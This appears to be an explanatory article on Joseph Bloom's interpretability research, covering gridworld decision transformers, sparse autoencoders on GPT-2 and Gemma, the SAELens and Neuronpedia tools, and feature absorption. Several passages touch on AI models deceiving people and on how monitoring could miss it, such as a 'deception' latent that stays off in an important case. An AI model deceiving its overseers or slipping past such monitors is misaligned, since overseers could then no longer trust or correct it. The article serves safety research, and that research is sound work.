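# Joseph Bloom's work on sparse autoencoders, open interpretability tools and white-box AI safety

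## 2023: Explaining the behaviour of small gridworld agents

Joseph Bloom is an Australian researcher who studies the internal workings of neural networks to make them safer. He holds a double degree in computational biology and statistics from the University of Melbourne, according to his profile from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with established ones. He entered the field through ARENA, a machine learning engineering course for people who want to work on AI safety, and spent 2023 as a grant-funded independent researcher. He then joined MATS under Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. He now heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

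A neural network learns its rules through training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are right. Reading those numbers tells a person almost nothing about how the network reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Bloom started with about the simplest agents he could find, small models that steer a figure around a grid of squares, where anyone watching can see every option and knows which move is right.

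### How the models work

These networks are transformers, the kind of network used in today's chatbots. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (in a chatbot, pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute a result, then adds that result to it. This running total is called the residual stream.

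Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. One calculation sets how much weight each token gets, and another sets what the head adds as a result. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token's vector at a time. At the end, the network converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible output. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations.

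A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction among its activations. For example, "there is a wall ahead" could be a feature, and the further an activation vector extends in the matching direction, the more strongly the network represents a wall. Researchers can test what a component does by ablating it, which means deleting its output or replacing it with an average, and observing what changes. If an agent starts hitting obstacles after an attention head is ablated, that head was involved in avoiding them.

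Bloom's agents were decision transformers, which learn to act from recordings instead of by trial and error. The recordings show another agent playing, and each moment is labelled with the reward that agent went on to collect, called the "reward-to-go". The transformer learns to predict the next action from that number and from what the agent could see. When the trained model plays, the user sets the number. If it is high, the model picks moves that appeared in winning games, while at −1 it plays like an agent on its way to losing. The user can therefore switch one network between several behaviours by changing the number, which Bloom compared to flashing lights on and off to see where they are.

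### Dodging obstacles with a single layer

The first study, *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (February 2023), began as Bloom's final project at ARENA, on a suggestion from Paul Colognese. The task was Dynamic Obstacles, a MiniGrid game in which the agent has to reach a green square in the corner while obstacles move at random. The agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the square, with less for taking longer. It loses a point if it walks into a wall or an obstacle, which ends the game.

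Bloom trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on this game, then fitted decision transformers of various sizes to recordings from its whole training run, including the bad games. The model that most reliably played well had one layer, two attention heads and a width of 128, and received no information from earlier timesteps. He also removed some standard components, such as layer normalisation, that would have made the computation harder to analyse. The score for each action was then the sum of contributions from the heads, the MLP and the input embedding. Only the differences between scores affect the choice of action, so Bloom mostly tracked how much each contribution raised the score for "forward" relative to "right".

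The model responded to the dial roughly as it should at three settings. (It could not match a request for exactly 1, because of the time penalty, so Bloom used 0.90.)

| Requested reward | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | yes | yes | no |

The agent was less accurate in between. When asked for a low positive reward, it tended to score higher than requested, which Bloom attributed to the small number of such games in the recordings.

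He then ablated the components one at a time. Without head 0, an agent with a requested reward of −1 walked into the goal when it approached from above, which it had previously avoided doing. It still avoided the goal from the left until Bloom ablated the MLP. Goal avoidance, which looks like one behaviour to a person watching the game, therefore depended on different components in this network for different directions of approach. Without head 1, an agent with a requested reward of 0.90 ran into obstacles. The MLP also amplified the output of both heads, so removing a head weakened the MLP's contribution too.

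Bloom could partly explain how head 1 works. When the requested reward is positive, the token that carries it pushes the model towards "forward". When the square ahead is not empty, the head shifts its attention from that token to the observation. This removes the push towards "forward", and the head's output instead lowers the score for "forward" if the object ahead has a high code number.

MiniGrid describes each square with code numbers for its object and colour, and Bloom had fed these to the network raw. An obstacle is object 6 and the goal is object 8, so the network's input for an obstacle was three quarters of its input for a goal. Bloom regretted not using the usual remedy, one-hot encoding, which gives every type of object its own on/off entry.

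A short calculation shows the damage. For the square directly in front of the agent, the input embedding contributes 0.27 × (object code) − 0.742 × (colour code) to "forward over right". A wall has object code 2 and colour code 5, so it contributes 0.54 − 3.71 = −3.17.

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Push towards "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
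| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

Walls happen to have a high colour number, so the negative weight on colour affects them strongly. For an obstacle, the two terms nearly cancel. The embedding alone is therefore enough to stop the agent at a wall, but at an obstacle it has little effect either way, and head 1 has to stop the agent. Bloom concluded that his encoding was the direct reason the model avoided walls so much more strongly than obstacles. He also thought it was why earlier versions that learned to avoid obstacles then avoided the goal.

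The encoding may be only part of the explanation. The model had to avoid walls at every requested reward but obstacles only at some, and it embedded the observation before the requested reward could have any influence. It might well have learned wall avoidance in the embedding under any encoding. Bloom later wrote in the comments on LessWrong, the forum where he published the study, that a cleaner encoding had given mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret.

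Bloom called the analysis a proof of concept and practice, and said he did not consider it rigorous evidence. The network was tiny and had three actions to choose from, and he had tuned its training to make it as interpretable as possible, running it long after its performance had levelled off. When a reader remarked on how cleanly the behaviours separated into components, Bloom said he had not expected it either and saw no strong reason for it to hold in larger models. He released his training scripts and an app as a code library, also named *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. In the app, a researcher can play the game by hand and watch the model's activations at every step.

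### MemoryDT

The obstacle-dodging agent needed no memory, so its task didn't use most of a transformer's strengths. In May 2023, Bloom presented the next model, MemoryDT, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. The model had three layers with eight heads each, a width of 256, a context of about nine timesteps and a one-hot encoding.

The agent starts each game beside a key or a ball. It walks down a corridor to the far end, where there is a key on one side and a ball on the other, and earns a reward for going to the one that matches the object at the start. Bloom calls the object at the start the instruction and the two at the end the targets. Only the instruction and the arrangement of the targets change, so the game has four versions. By the time the agent has to turn, the instruction is out of sight, so the model has to retrieve it from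 its record of earlier observations.

The training data came from 24,000 games played by another agent that had mastered the task. In two thirds of them, Bloom made that agent choose its actions far more randomly so that the recordings would include failures and recoveries. MemoryDT learned a fixed routine of taking four steps forward, turning, and walking to the matching object. When the requested reward was 0, it turned the other way. In one of the four versions, when a high reward was requested, it turned around and looked at the instruction again before choosing. But when the requested reward was 0 in that version, it turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time without looking again, so it evidently already had the information it needed.

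Bloom could not explain this. His May post mostly described the model's behaviour, which he called model psychology, with a few leads on mechanism. He ended it with "Well, I don't understand this model, yet, and I take that personally!" He had a reason to persist because MemoryDT, like a language model, is a transformer that learns by predicting the next item in a recorded sequence and that users steer through its input. Bloom thought goals and consistent choices would be far easier to study in an agent walking to a key than in a chatbot asked to start a business.

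In October, Bloom and his collaborator Jay Bailey published a more solid result in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023), which focused on the model's input embeddings. MemoryDT has a learned vector for each elementary fact, such as "key at position (2,6)", and represents an observation as the sum of the vectors for everything in view. No single one of these vectors stands for "the instruction is a key", because the instruction appears at different positions depending on where the agent is. Any representation of that concept must have formed during training.

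To look for it, they measured how closely each pair of vectors aligned in direction and sorted the vectors into clusters. One cluster held keys and balls at exactly the positions where the instruction can appear. They then ran a principal component analysis on it, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction accounted for 60% of the variation and separated keys from balls regardless of position, with keys on one side of zero and balls on the other. Bloom and Bailey took this to be the instruction feature. The second direction made less sense to them. The technique forces its directions to be at right angles to each other, which real features need not be.

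A direction that separates keys from balls could still have no effect on the model's behaviour. The additive design made it possible to test this by adding objects to the observation. If the real instruction is a key at (2,6), its vector moves the total one way along the instruction direction, and adding balls at (0,5) and (4,2) moves it back the other way. If the feature matters, the model should then behave as though the instruction were a ball, even though no observation in its training data contained such a combination.

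The tricks mostly worked. Bloom and Bailey scored each one by its effect on the agent's preference between left and right, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the same effect as actually swapping the instruction. Two decoys together usually scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and at most 0.92. Single decoys were less consistent. About half the time, one produced roughly half the effect, as simple addition would predict, but in one case a key at (0,5) scored 0.43 and a key at (4,2) only 0.03. The pairs fell short of 1 at least partly because two decoys moved the observation less far along the instruction direction than a real swap did.

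Decoys change more in an observation than this one feature, so Bloom and Bailey also intervened directly, varying the amount of the instruction direction while leaving the objects unchanged. The preference between left and right changed in much the same way as it had with the decoys, and they concluded that the feature accounted for the decoys' full effect. They judged the match from plots, so there may be smaller effects by other routes, but it is good evidence that the model uses the direction. The same decoys also worked on a variant of MemoryDT trained on the same data, which Bloom and Bailey did not find surprising because the two models were so similar.

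The intervention also exposed a flaw in the model. A perfect player would reverse its turn whenever the instruction changed. With one arrangement of the targets and a high requested reward, MemoryDT still favoured the same turn after the feature had changed sign. The reason depends on how the later layers use the feature, and the study treated those layers as a black box.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on LessWrong, liked the project but doubted that such a simple model mattered for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Bloom answered that this depends on whether small models follow the same rules as large ones, whether studying small models reveals those rules, and whether the rules are worth knowing. He thought MemoryDT was more relevant than most toy models because it had over a million parameters and an architecture and training method close to those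 of language models. Steiner also guessed that intervening on features would work much the same way in larger models. Bloom was less sure, because features in a large model might overlap or take up whole regions of the activation space instead of single directions. He saw that as a reason to understand some simple models very well before moving on.

This answer only partly addresses Steiner's worry. Bloom and Bailey had built the input as a sum of separate vectors, and they knew everything that could appear in it. A researcher studying the inside of a language model has neither advantage. Bloom made the same point about the training data, and he expected sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into simpler parts, to find the features instead.

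### The dispute over interpretability's usefulness

By then Bloom had become involved in a wider argument about whether interpretability research was worth the effort. He believed that newcomers to alignment research tended to do too much theory or too much experimental work, and that people who only ran experiments often struggled to say why their results would matter. On 17 August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël, who taught courses on AI safety, raised the same question about the whole field in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

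He argued that for nearly every benefit people hoped to get from interpretability, some other method would probably deliver it sooner. He doubted, for example, that people could identify dangerous systems by listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to pictures of guns might mean that the system is dangerous or just that it can recognise a gun. The properties that worried him, such as skill at hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation, are abilities of the whole system, and a system can deceive people without any single deceptive part. He thought monitoring the reasoning that models write out in words would be easier. He also feared that insights into how networks work would help people build more powerful ones, and that too many beginners were going into interpretability, which was the subject of 14 of the 16 final projects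 at ARENA that June. He did not want the work to stop altogether, and he made a partial exception for "retargeting the search", which means finding where a system represents its goal and swapping in a better one. Even there, he doubted that the available techniques could be relied on against deception.

Bloom replied in the comments as one of the junior researchers in question and disagreed strongly. He agreed with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had objected that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, and with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who saw interpretability as a source of new tools for other safety methods. Bloom said his strongest motive for working in the field was the exception that Charbel-Raphaël had allowed. His experiments that year did not get that far. The October study would change MemoryDT's representation of its instruction, but not its goal.

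His main argument, drawn from medicine, was that partial understanding can be enough to act on. Biologists understand the immune system imperfectly, yet they have learned to redirect it against cancer, which would have seemed unimaginable not long before. The comparison is weaker for deception, because doctors can check whether a tumour has shrunk, but a deceptive model's visible results can't be trusted.

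Bloom partly conceded the point about features and whole systems. He found it quite plausible that the theories then being developed would not extend to the phenomena that matter most for alignment. Those phenomena might belong to something like a nervous system, while researchers were still working out the biochemistry. But he argued that biochemistry is hugely relevant to neuroscience, in a way that transistors are not to software. A commenter replied that engineers study transistors to make computers faster and cheaper, while safer software comes from testing, standards and legal liability.

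## 2024: Training sparse autoencoders and building shared tools

At the start of 2024, Bloom switched from studying gridworld agents to studying language models, and began training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the models' features. He did this work at MATS, where Nanda and the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy supervised him.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The obvious thing to read is the neuron, a single unit in an MLP. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher who sees one active can't tell which of them is in the text. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm while few features are present at once, but it means that features don't line up with neurons. (Some researchers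 questioned this picture in 2026 and went back to studying neurons.)

An SAE is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. It rebuilds each activation vector from a few units, called latents, out of a very large number:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and f lists how active each latent is. The first line, the encoder, subtracts a baseline, b_dec, and computes one score per latent. ReLU turns negative scores into zero, so a latent is either off or active by some positive amount. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, by that latent's activity, then sums the results and adds the baseline back.

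Training adjusts the matrices and baselines to make the loss small. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. With that term alone, an SAE with far more latents than dimensions could reconstruct every input perfectly from a meaningless mixture of hundreds of latents. The second term is a penalty equal to the total activity of all the latents multiplied by λ, which pushes training toward using few of them. Researchers would prefer to penalize the number of active latents, known as L0, but that count changes in jumps, and training needs a loss that changes smoothly. They also usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate.

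Neither term measures whether a person can understand the latents, and training can go wrong in two ways. A dead latent never activates, so it gets no training signal and that part of the SAE is permanently wasted. A dense latent activates on more than about 1% of tokens. Dense latents greatly improve the reconstruction but rarely seem to mean anything. Lowering λ produces fewer dead latents but more dense ones, and Bloom said that avoiding both had felt like "a bit of an art form".

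### The GPT-2 Small release

In February 2024 Bloom published *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, along with twelve SAEs for an old OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers had already studied heavily. Each SAE reads the residual stream just before one of the model's twelve layers. The stream has 768 dimensions, and Bloom used 32 latents per dimension, or 24,576 per SAE. He trained each SAE on 300 million tokens of web text.

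To test an SAE, he replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and measured the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. The intact model's loss is about 3.3.

| Layer | L0 | Latents not dead | Variance explained | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 80% | 99% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 26 | 86% | 97% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 50 | 100% | 94% | 3.44 |
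| 9 | 71 | 100% | 92% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 59 | 100% | 93% | 3.57 |

Even at layer 9, where L0 is highest, fewer than 0.3% of the latents are active on a typical token.

The new SAEs were also faster to train. A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with about 50,000 latents on a billion tokens, but the new ones took three hours and had similar scores. He attributed much of the improvement to "ghost gradients", a technique from the AI company Anthropic that pushes dead latents towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct.

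Within a day someone found a bug in his version. A dead latent's score is always negative. The trick passes that score through an exponential, which keeps the gradient from being zero, but Bloom's code applied ReLU first and turned every such score into zero, so training got no signal about how to make those latents activate again. Bloom noted the error at the top of the post and ran further tests. He found that the SAEs were still good, and that the later layers had few dead latents because he had also halved the number of latents. A correct version of the trick reduced dead latents further.

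His correction fits the numbers, since half the latents and 30% of the tokens come to 15% of the work, and three hours is 15% of twenty. The speed-up came from doing a smaller job. Bloom had also changed the training to start with small steps and to set the baseline near the middle of the activations from the outset, which may have helped the smaller job suffice.

Readers on LessWrong disputed his remark that the reconstruction was "pretty good". One pointed out that a rise of 0.3 in loss is roughly the gap between Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 410M, a model in the same family about a seventh of the size. That rise came from inserting a single SAE, and the errors of several might add up. Another reader replied that the two losses were measured on different texts, split into tokens in different ways, but guessed that the comparison was about right. The 0.3 figure fits the worst of the twelve SAEs,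 at layer 11. Most of the others raised the loss by about 0.15. Bloom accepted the point and proposed adding "as compared to our previous results" to his remark. He had not tried inserting several SAEs at once, but he had seen errors from early layers spread into later ones.

The readers then argued about whether this matters. One thought that an SAE could still explain a narrow task or help monitor a model without preserving all the model's abilities. The original critic replied that almost any decomposition will reconstruct the activations perfectly on a narrow enough set of inputs, so success there gives no reason to think that the latents are the quantities the network computes with.

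A different reader tried to reproduce the scores for two layers and got much worse losses. After some days of comparing code, Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, found the cause. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, and the reconstructions deteriorated sharply beyond that length. Anyone who used the SAEs on longer texts would get bad results for no obvious reason. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a text, so training an SAE on only the first 128 positions does not prepare it for the rest. Bloom said the effect surprised him and that he would train on longer passages.

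Bloom had introduced SAEs in the post as a major scientific breakthrough, comparable to DNA sequencing. Knowing an organism's genome doesn't cure its diseases, but biologists would never have found some treatments without it. He hoped that seeing a model's internals might likewise make it possible to treat some kinds of AI misalignment that couldn't be treated otherwise. He also used the comparison to question his own results. If a biologist sequences a gene with one or two errors and puts the copy back into a bacterium, it may die, so a small rise in loss could hide a serious mistake. Biologists also repeat their sequencing runs, and he wanted researchers to train many SAEs on the same model and check that they found the same features. He acknowledged that the method itself might be at fault, since some features might really be dense.

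### Two early uses

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and the engineer Johnny Lin (2024) tried a low-compute way to work out what a latent does. They multiplied the latent's direction by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to produce its output, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. Each number measures how much the latent directly raises or lowers that token's score. For most latents in the layer 8 SAE, these numbers formed a bell curve with a few outliers at the top, often for related words.

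Some latents had curves with two humps, which separated tokens by whether they begin with a space or a capital letter. Latents whose curves had a thick upper tail promoted a whole class of tokens, such as digits or verbs of a certain form. A few latents had extreme outliers and mostly seemed to predict a closing bracket or quotation mark. Curves with a thick lower tail suggested latents that suppress a class of tokens.

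They identified the classes with a test that biologists use to check whether a known group of genes is unusually active. They ranked all tokens by a latent's effect and walked down the list, raising a running total for each token in a chosen set and lowering it for each token outside. A high peak in the total means that the set's tokens are concentrated near the top of the list. The test showed that latent 89 promotes tokens in capitals generally, whereas its dashboard, which lists only the most affected tokens, had suggested that it promotes pairs of capital letters.

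The test could also mislead. Latent 2896 scored highly for boys' names, but it often activated on punctuation after "he" or "his", and it raised the model's prediction of "Mr" and lowered its predictions of words connected with women. Bloom and Lin did not estimate how many latents were of each kind or calculate statistical significance. Their method also misses any effect that passes through later layers. *Query Lens*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the approach to those indirect effects and to the inputs that activate a latent.

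Attention heads can be as hard to interpret as neurons. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) concatenated the outputs of all the heads in a layer and trained one SAE on the result. Each latent's direction divides into one slice per head, and the relative length of a slice shows how much that head contributes. Krzyzanowski inspected the ten latents most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the team estimated that about 90% of heads have at least two different functions.

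The SAEs also helped explain why models have several induction heads that look redundant, which was an old puzzle. Induction heads detect a repeating sequence and predict that it will continue as before. In layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, the latents suggested that head 1 needs a match of at least two tokens, while head 5 can work from one. Kissane tested this without the SAEs by taking real passages with a longer match and changing a token so that the match was only one token long. Head 1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

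Another case concerned sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives something to someone. GPT-2 predicts "Mary" as the recipient, and earlier researchers knew that it uses a signal about where the repeated name first appeared. The SAE latents suggested that the signal is whether that name came before or after "and". The team replaced the relevant activations with ones from sentences that had different names and extra filler but the same order around "and", and the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. It kept 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside".

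In these cases the researchers took an idea from the SAE and tested it with a separate experiment. This partly answers the LessWrong critic's objection, because a poor SAE used this way is more likely to make researchers miss something than believe something false. Bloom contributed the study's only SAE for Gemma 2B, a Google model many times larger than GPT-2 Small. The SAE recovered 75% of the loss, the lowest figure in the study, on a scale where 0% means deleting the layer's output and 100% means leaving it intact. The team could interpret 66% of a sample of 30 latents, compared with an average of 80% for GPT-2 Small. The larger model did not look easier to analyze with SAEs, though one SAE at one layer is weak evidence.

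### Tools for other researchers

Most of this work depended on shared software. TransformerLens, which Bloom maintained for a time according to his MATS profile, lets researchers load an open language model and read or overwrite its activations at any step. His training code grew into the library SAELens. Researchers can use it to train an SAE by choosing a model, a location in it, training text and a sparsity setting. They can also load someone else's SAE with a few lines of code and see which latents a sentence activates. Bloom also released SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2B, including one with 16,384 latents at layer 12. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* still includes the settings for that SAE as an example to copy.

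An SAE's thousands of latents are of little use unless researchers can inspect them. Anthropic had published dashboards for its own SAEs, with a page for each latent showing the passages that activate it most, the tokens it promotes and how often it is active. Callum McDougall recreated these dashboards in SAE-Vis, a tool that generates them for any SAE, and Bloom used it for the GPT-2 release.

Lin then put the latents on Neuronpedia, a website he had started in 2023 as a reference for GPT-2's neurons. Lin (2025) recalled in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site had been running a game in which people wrote explanations of neurons. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored better than GPT-4's. But the game addressed only one research question, and in early 2024 Lin dropped it at Bloom's direction to build tools for researchers. By the relaunch in March, described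 in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the site had over 600,000 dashboards. Lin did the engineering full-time, and Bloom helped decide what to build.

Neuronpedia, for example, has a dashboard for latent 92 of the SAE that Bloom trained on the residual stream before layer 6. The SAE has 24,576 latents. To make the dashboard, the software ran the SAE over about 3.1 million tokens of web text. Latent 92 was active on 0.035% of them, or roughly 1,100, so it is far from either dead or dense. It most strongly promotes the tokens "date", "dates" and "release", and the tokens it suppresses are mostly word fragments with no clear theme. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "keywords related to software releases and updates".

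The label describes the text that activates the latent, and the token list describes how the latent changes the model's prediction. The two are consistent if the latent activates near the word "release" and makes "date" more likely as the next word. This explanation is still a guess, because the passages that activate the latent most strongly can differ from the others that activate it. Neuronpedia therefore lets users enter their own sentences and see whether the latent activates.

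A commenter on the relaunch suggested that an SAE might be finding patterns in the text that the model never uses. The Neuronpedia team replied that Anthropic had trained SAEs on a model with random weights and got noticeably different latents, many of them tied to single tokens. They admitted that this didn't settle the question, since a model has its own reasons to represent patterns in its text, and they couldn't say what observation would distinguish the two cases. They also didn't assume that SAEs would succeed, and hoped the site would help people discover quickly if the method was bad.

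The largest early test of these tools came on 31 July 2024, when Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia hosted the interactive demonstration, which introduces beginners to the internals of a two-billion-parameter model, and Google DeepMind thanked Lin, Bloom and their colleague Curt Tigges for their help. Producing the dashboards took so much computing that, with about a fifth of them done, the group applied for a separate grant through the funding site Manifund.

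### Decode Research and the tools in 2026

The March announcement described Neuronpedia as an experiment with a year's funding from the Long Term Future Fund, and said that it was not an AI safety organisation. Later in 2024, Bloom co-founded Decode Research, which brought SAELens and Neuronpedia together in one organisation. MATS calls Decode Research an AI safety organisation, and a charity called Ashgro hosts it.

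Bloom and David Chanin maintained SAELens together at first. According to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), Chanin is now its active developer. The library is in its sixth major version and works with any model written in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks.

The library's developers now label the kind of SAE that Bloom released in 2024 a legacy design and recommend BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAEs for most purposes. BatchTopK drops the penalty on activity and keeps only the strongest latents, with a fixed average number per token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets activations below it to zero. The library also supports Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller groups of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. This is meant to reduce absorption, in which a general latent fails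 to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

By November 2025, about 1,000 people had bookmarked SAELens on the code-sharing site GitHub and 196 had copied it. Researchers outside Decode have since packaged SAEs for newer models, such as Olmo 3, so that others can load them with SAELens. Neuronpedia hosts work from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, and Google DeepMind used it again for the demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. This suggests that researchers find the tools convenient, but it doesn't show how often the tools have led to a correct explanation of a model.

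Lin made Neuronpedia's code and data public in March 2025, and the site has since expanded beyond SAEs. Users can now trace the steps by which a model reaches an answer, change its behaviour by adding vectors to its activations, and browse more than 36,000 attention heads. The site still hosts Bloom's twelve SAEs, and it still covers neurons, its original subject. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons from ten models, and the site added a new set for GPT-2 Small in November 2026.

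## 2024–2025: Testing what sparse autoencoders find

In March 2024, a few weeks after Bloom released his GPT-2 SAEs, another researcher reported a discouraging test of the method on LessWrong. The test used OthelloGPT, a small language model that learns from lists of moves in the board game Othello and never sees a board. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained here on the activations of one layer, can still tell whether a square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's. This gives 180 facts, three for each square except the four central ones, which are never empty. The researcher trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the same layer and looked for latents that matched those facts. Only nine did, and all nine detected whether a square was empty.

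Bloom had doubts about the SAE itself. About 122 of its latents were active at a time, which he thought might be too many, and nobody had checked how well the model predicted moves when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. He also suspected that sharing one set of weights between the encoder and decoder made the SAE worse. The researcher tried separate weights and earlier layers, and the count rose from 9 to 33.

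His main objection would have applied even to a perfect SAE, because the model may not compute with the individual squares people use to describe an Othello position. A probe can find whatever its trainer has labelled, as long as the information is there in a simple form, whereas an SAE is trained to find the units that reconstruct the activations most sparsely. Since nobody knew how OthelloGPT chose its moves, it was unclear which units those should be. Bloom also expected the sparsity penalty to favour merged units. Even if the model represented A by itself, an SAE might learn one latent for "A and B" and another for "A without B", because it could then represent A and B together with one active latent instead of two. In that case, small groups of latents should classify the squares well, and he wanted someone to test this.

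The researcher softened the claims that Bloom had called overstated, but still worried that an SAE could miss concepts a model uses, even when people can understand both those concepts and the latents the SAE finds. Bloom's argument explains how this could happen, but it is no less of a problem for someone who needs to find one particular concept.

Later studies of board-game models reported better results for SAEs. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) found SAE latents that detect interpretable properties of the board in chess and Othello models. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compared SAEs with probes on OthelloGPT and concluded that SAEs separate the model's compositional features more robustly, while probes mainly pick up features useful for classification.

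### Splitting and absorption

Later in 2024 Bloom supervised a team at LASR Labs, a London programme for AI safety research, that tested SAEs on identifying the first letter of a word, a task with indisputable answers. The team reported its results in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024).

Researchers already knew that a general latent in a small SAE often splits into several specific ones in a larger SAE. In one Gemma Scope SAE, for example, the team found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". This split does little harm, since the two latents together still cover the letter and a person can tell what each one detects.

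The team also found a worse kind of splitting, which they named feature absorption. A latent seems to track a general property but stays off for some inputs that have it, because a more specific latent has taken over its job there. The sparsity penalty causes this whenever one feature implies another. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short". Suppose that both have length 1, that they are at right angles, and that c never appears without p. On the word "short", the SAE has to rebuild p + c, and it can do so in two ways:

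Separate latents: p + c = 1 × p + 1 × c, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2

One merged latent: p + c = √2 × (p + c)/√2, with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41

Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favors the sparser one. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off for "short", or the SAE would add p twice. It can stay off because the encoder and decoder have separate weights. The encoder can use the direction p − c, which gives 1 when p appears alone and 0 when c is also present, while the decoder still adds p.

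Training can also reach absorption gradually, because every small step towards it lowers the loss. If the specific latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent's role, the penalty on "short" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for a simpler case in which the merged direction may grow longer and the penalty falls to 1.

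To look for absorption in a real model, they asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of various words, and it usually answered correctly. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at the word. In each Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, they found the latent closest to each probe and compared how well the two identified words starting with that letter. No SAE matched the probes. Latents in the sparsest SAEs were usually right when they activated but missed many words, while latents in the least sparse SAEs missed fewer words but often activated on words starting with other letters.

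A person could easily mistake latent 6510 in one layer 3 SAE for a clean detector of tokens that start with "S". It activates on most of them, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which activates on variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" probe as latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "S" direction.

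When the team ablated latent 1085, the model's score for "S" fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters. Ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left, and the effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the part of the latent that lies along the probe's direction, which a person would not expect from reading the latent's label.

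The team found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so simply training bigger ones will not remove it. Their count was conservative because it included a word only if the main latent was completely off and a single other latent clearly dominated. It also could not cover roughly the last third of Gemma's layers, because by then the model has already moved the letter information to the position where it outputs its answer.

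A reader on LessWrong asked why absorption counts as a fault, since the latent might really mean "starts with E, except 'elephant'" and only the label would need correcting. Bloom answered that absorption makes SAEs more confusing and hinders tracing circuits, the chains of components that produce a behaviour. Ideally, a spelling circuit would contain one "starts with E" latent. With absorption, it also contains many others, such as one for the token "Europe", which complicates the diagram. He told another reader that the work was about how SAEs obscure the workings of models, not about how models really work.

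For safety, the missing cases matter more than the untidy diagrams. A person can check a spelling latent against a dictionary, but nobody has a complete list of the times a model is deceptive. A latent labelled "deception" could stay off in an important case, and its dashboard would not reveal the failure because it shows only the passages where the latent is on.

### Trying to fix absorption

Bloom didn't know how the "starts with S" latent stayed off for particular words, but one of his guesses was that separate encoder and decoder weights allowed this. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up by members of the team, tested this guess with artificial activations made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they appeared independently, but when one appeared only alongside another, it merged those two into a latent with an activation of 1.42, almost exactly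 the √2 in the calculation above.

| Does the parent's strength vary in training? | Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
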